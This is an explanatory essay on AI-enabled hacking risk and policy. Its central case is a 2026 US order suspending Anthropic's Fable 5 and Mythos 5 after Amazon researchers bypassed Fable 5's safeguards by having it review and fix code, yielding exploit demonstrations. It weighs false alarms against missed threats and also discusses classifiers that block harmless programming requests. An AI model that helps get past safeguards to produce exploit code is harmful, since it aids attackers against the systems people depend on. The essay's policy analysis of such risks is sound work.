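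Warnings can also look wrong for a while. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking within months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November experts had seen software makers fix far more flaws, but no matching rise in attackers' use of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true, because attackers may use AI more without total attacks rising as fast. The NCSC added that the attackers were using no new weaknesses, which fits its May 2025 forecast.

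### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest dispute over a possible false alarm began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including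 Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

The public evidence for the order is thin. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known.

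On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

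Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside security experts also said that other models had the same abilities. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge "by all accounts". If so, withholding Fable 5 did little to keep these abilities from attackers.

### The government's case

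The government had reasons for concern besides Amazon's report. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. A small gap in those safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one, and officials had little time to check.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic over who was getting access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a report by *The Washington Post* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

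According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. The article also reports the most serious allegation, that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

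That would have justified swift action, but no public evidence supports it. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

The order was also a poor match for the stated danger. A technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why Anthropic's vetted partners should lose Mythos 5, though the worry about who had access to that model might. A restriction on foreigners wouldn't by itself have stopped an American criminal from using the technique.

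### Who objected, and what defenders lost

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that the technique only allowed secure code review, which defenders need, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

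In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos says Fable 5 alarmed the White House because it could write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. An attacker can build on such code, but a security team can also use it to understand what to protect. Stamos says only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

Others objected on legal grounds. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers it relied on for AI systems that people use over the internet. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

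Some people who work in security also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos in the first place.

The public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired as a result. Losing Fable 5 probably had a modest effect on security work, because the model already passed many security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Losing Mythos 5 had a larger effect, but only on its small group of users.

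The signatories' two main arguments are also in tension. If other models could do the same work, attackers gained little from Fable 5, but defenders also lost little when it disappeared. The case against the order doesn't need a large loss to defenders, though, because even a modest loss was too much if the order prevented almost no harm.

### How the suspension ended

On June 26, the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

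Defenders got back a less useful model, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Companies also still didn't know what would trigger the next order. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

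On the public evidence, Amazon's finding was a false alarm about what Fable 5 added to attackers' abilities, but a short pause to investigate was still defensible. Suppose an unnecessary 18-day suspension does an amount of harm F, and a missed threat does nine times as much. Suspension is then justified if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 10%. If the government could check the finding in three days, a false alarm would do only F/6 of harm, and the threshold for a pause would fall to 1/55, or about 2%. Much of the check consisted of giving the same code to other models, which government testers could probably have done within days.

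Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Riegler and colleagues, who see the suspension as a dispute about measurement, note that a finding scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result with similar effort. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero. Such a scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

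### The advice of December 1, 2026

The NCSC faced a similar uncertainty after the Astra models solved Zero Energy, but its response was much cheaper. On December 1, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes the advice:

- Disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, and install updates on the rest within hours instead of days.
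- Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can update or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside.
- Strengthen logins, keep tested backups and practice responding to an attack.

The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, and it did not claim to know how dangerous the models were. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of basic government security standards, but it expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks. It also expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

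Most of this advice is sound even for a company that thinks the NCSC overestimates AI. Human criminals also look for exposed systems and missing updates, so closing these gaps is useful even without an AI attack. In the rule, F is close to zero or even negative. Updating within hours is the main exception, because a faulty update can stop a hospital or factory from working. Such an organization may do better to disconnect a system while staff test the update.

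Developers have similar options. They can monitor for misuse, keep good records, and release a model to a small group before everyone else. These measures limit the damage if the model is more capable than the developer thought, and the developer can relax them if the model is less capable. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use causes far more needless disruption than these measures if the threat turns out to be small.

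### Safety margins and retesting

A *safety margin* means acting before the evidence reaches the danger level, in case the evidence is wrong. Used alone, it reduces missed threats but causes more false alarms. For example, Anthropic had Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique unlocked harmless behavior in this margin but not the dangerous abilities behind it. The margin therefore worked as intended, but it also helped cause the alarm. When a developer blocks a wider range of harmless behavior, there are more ways to get past a block without gaining anything dangerous. A severity scale would help officials tell such cases from serious ones.

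A developer can avoid much of this cost by applying the margin to the date of the next test instead of to the product. If the time horizon doubles every D months, then

months until models reach the threshold = D × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches eight hours, and its best model is measured at two hours. The gap is two doublings, which would take 9.4 months at AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. But if poor elicitation has hidden two thirds of the model's horizon, the true horizon is six hours, and the next models could cross the threshold in about two months. The developer should therefore test again within two months, but it doesn't need to restrict the present model yet. If progress is slower than feared, the developer will only have run an extra test.

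Restrictions also need review dates, because a false alarm does more harm the longer it lasts. An order that expired after a week unless government testers confirmed the danger would have protected the public from Fable 5 during testing, and the burden of proof would then have been on the government.

Organizations can treat their own risk assessments the same way. The NCSC now considers any made in 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and it has followed its own forecast to 2027 with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. Scheduling reviews by date alone may be too slow when a single model can overturn a forecast. In 2024, the NCSC said that its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI and that it should keep this assumption under review. With a more specific trigger, such as the first model to complete an undefended cyber range, readers would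 have known in April 2026 to review the forecast of May 2025.
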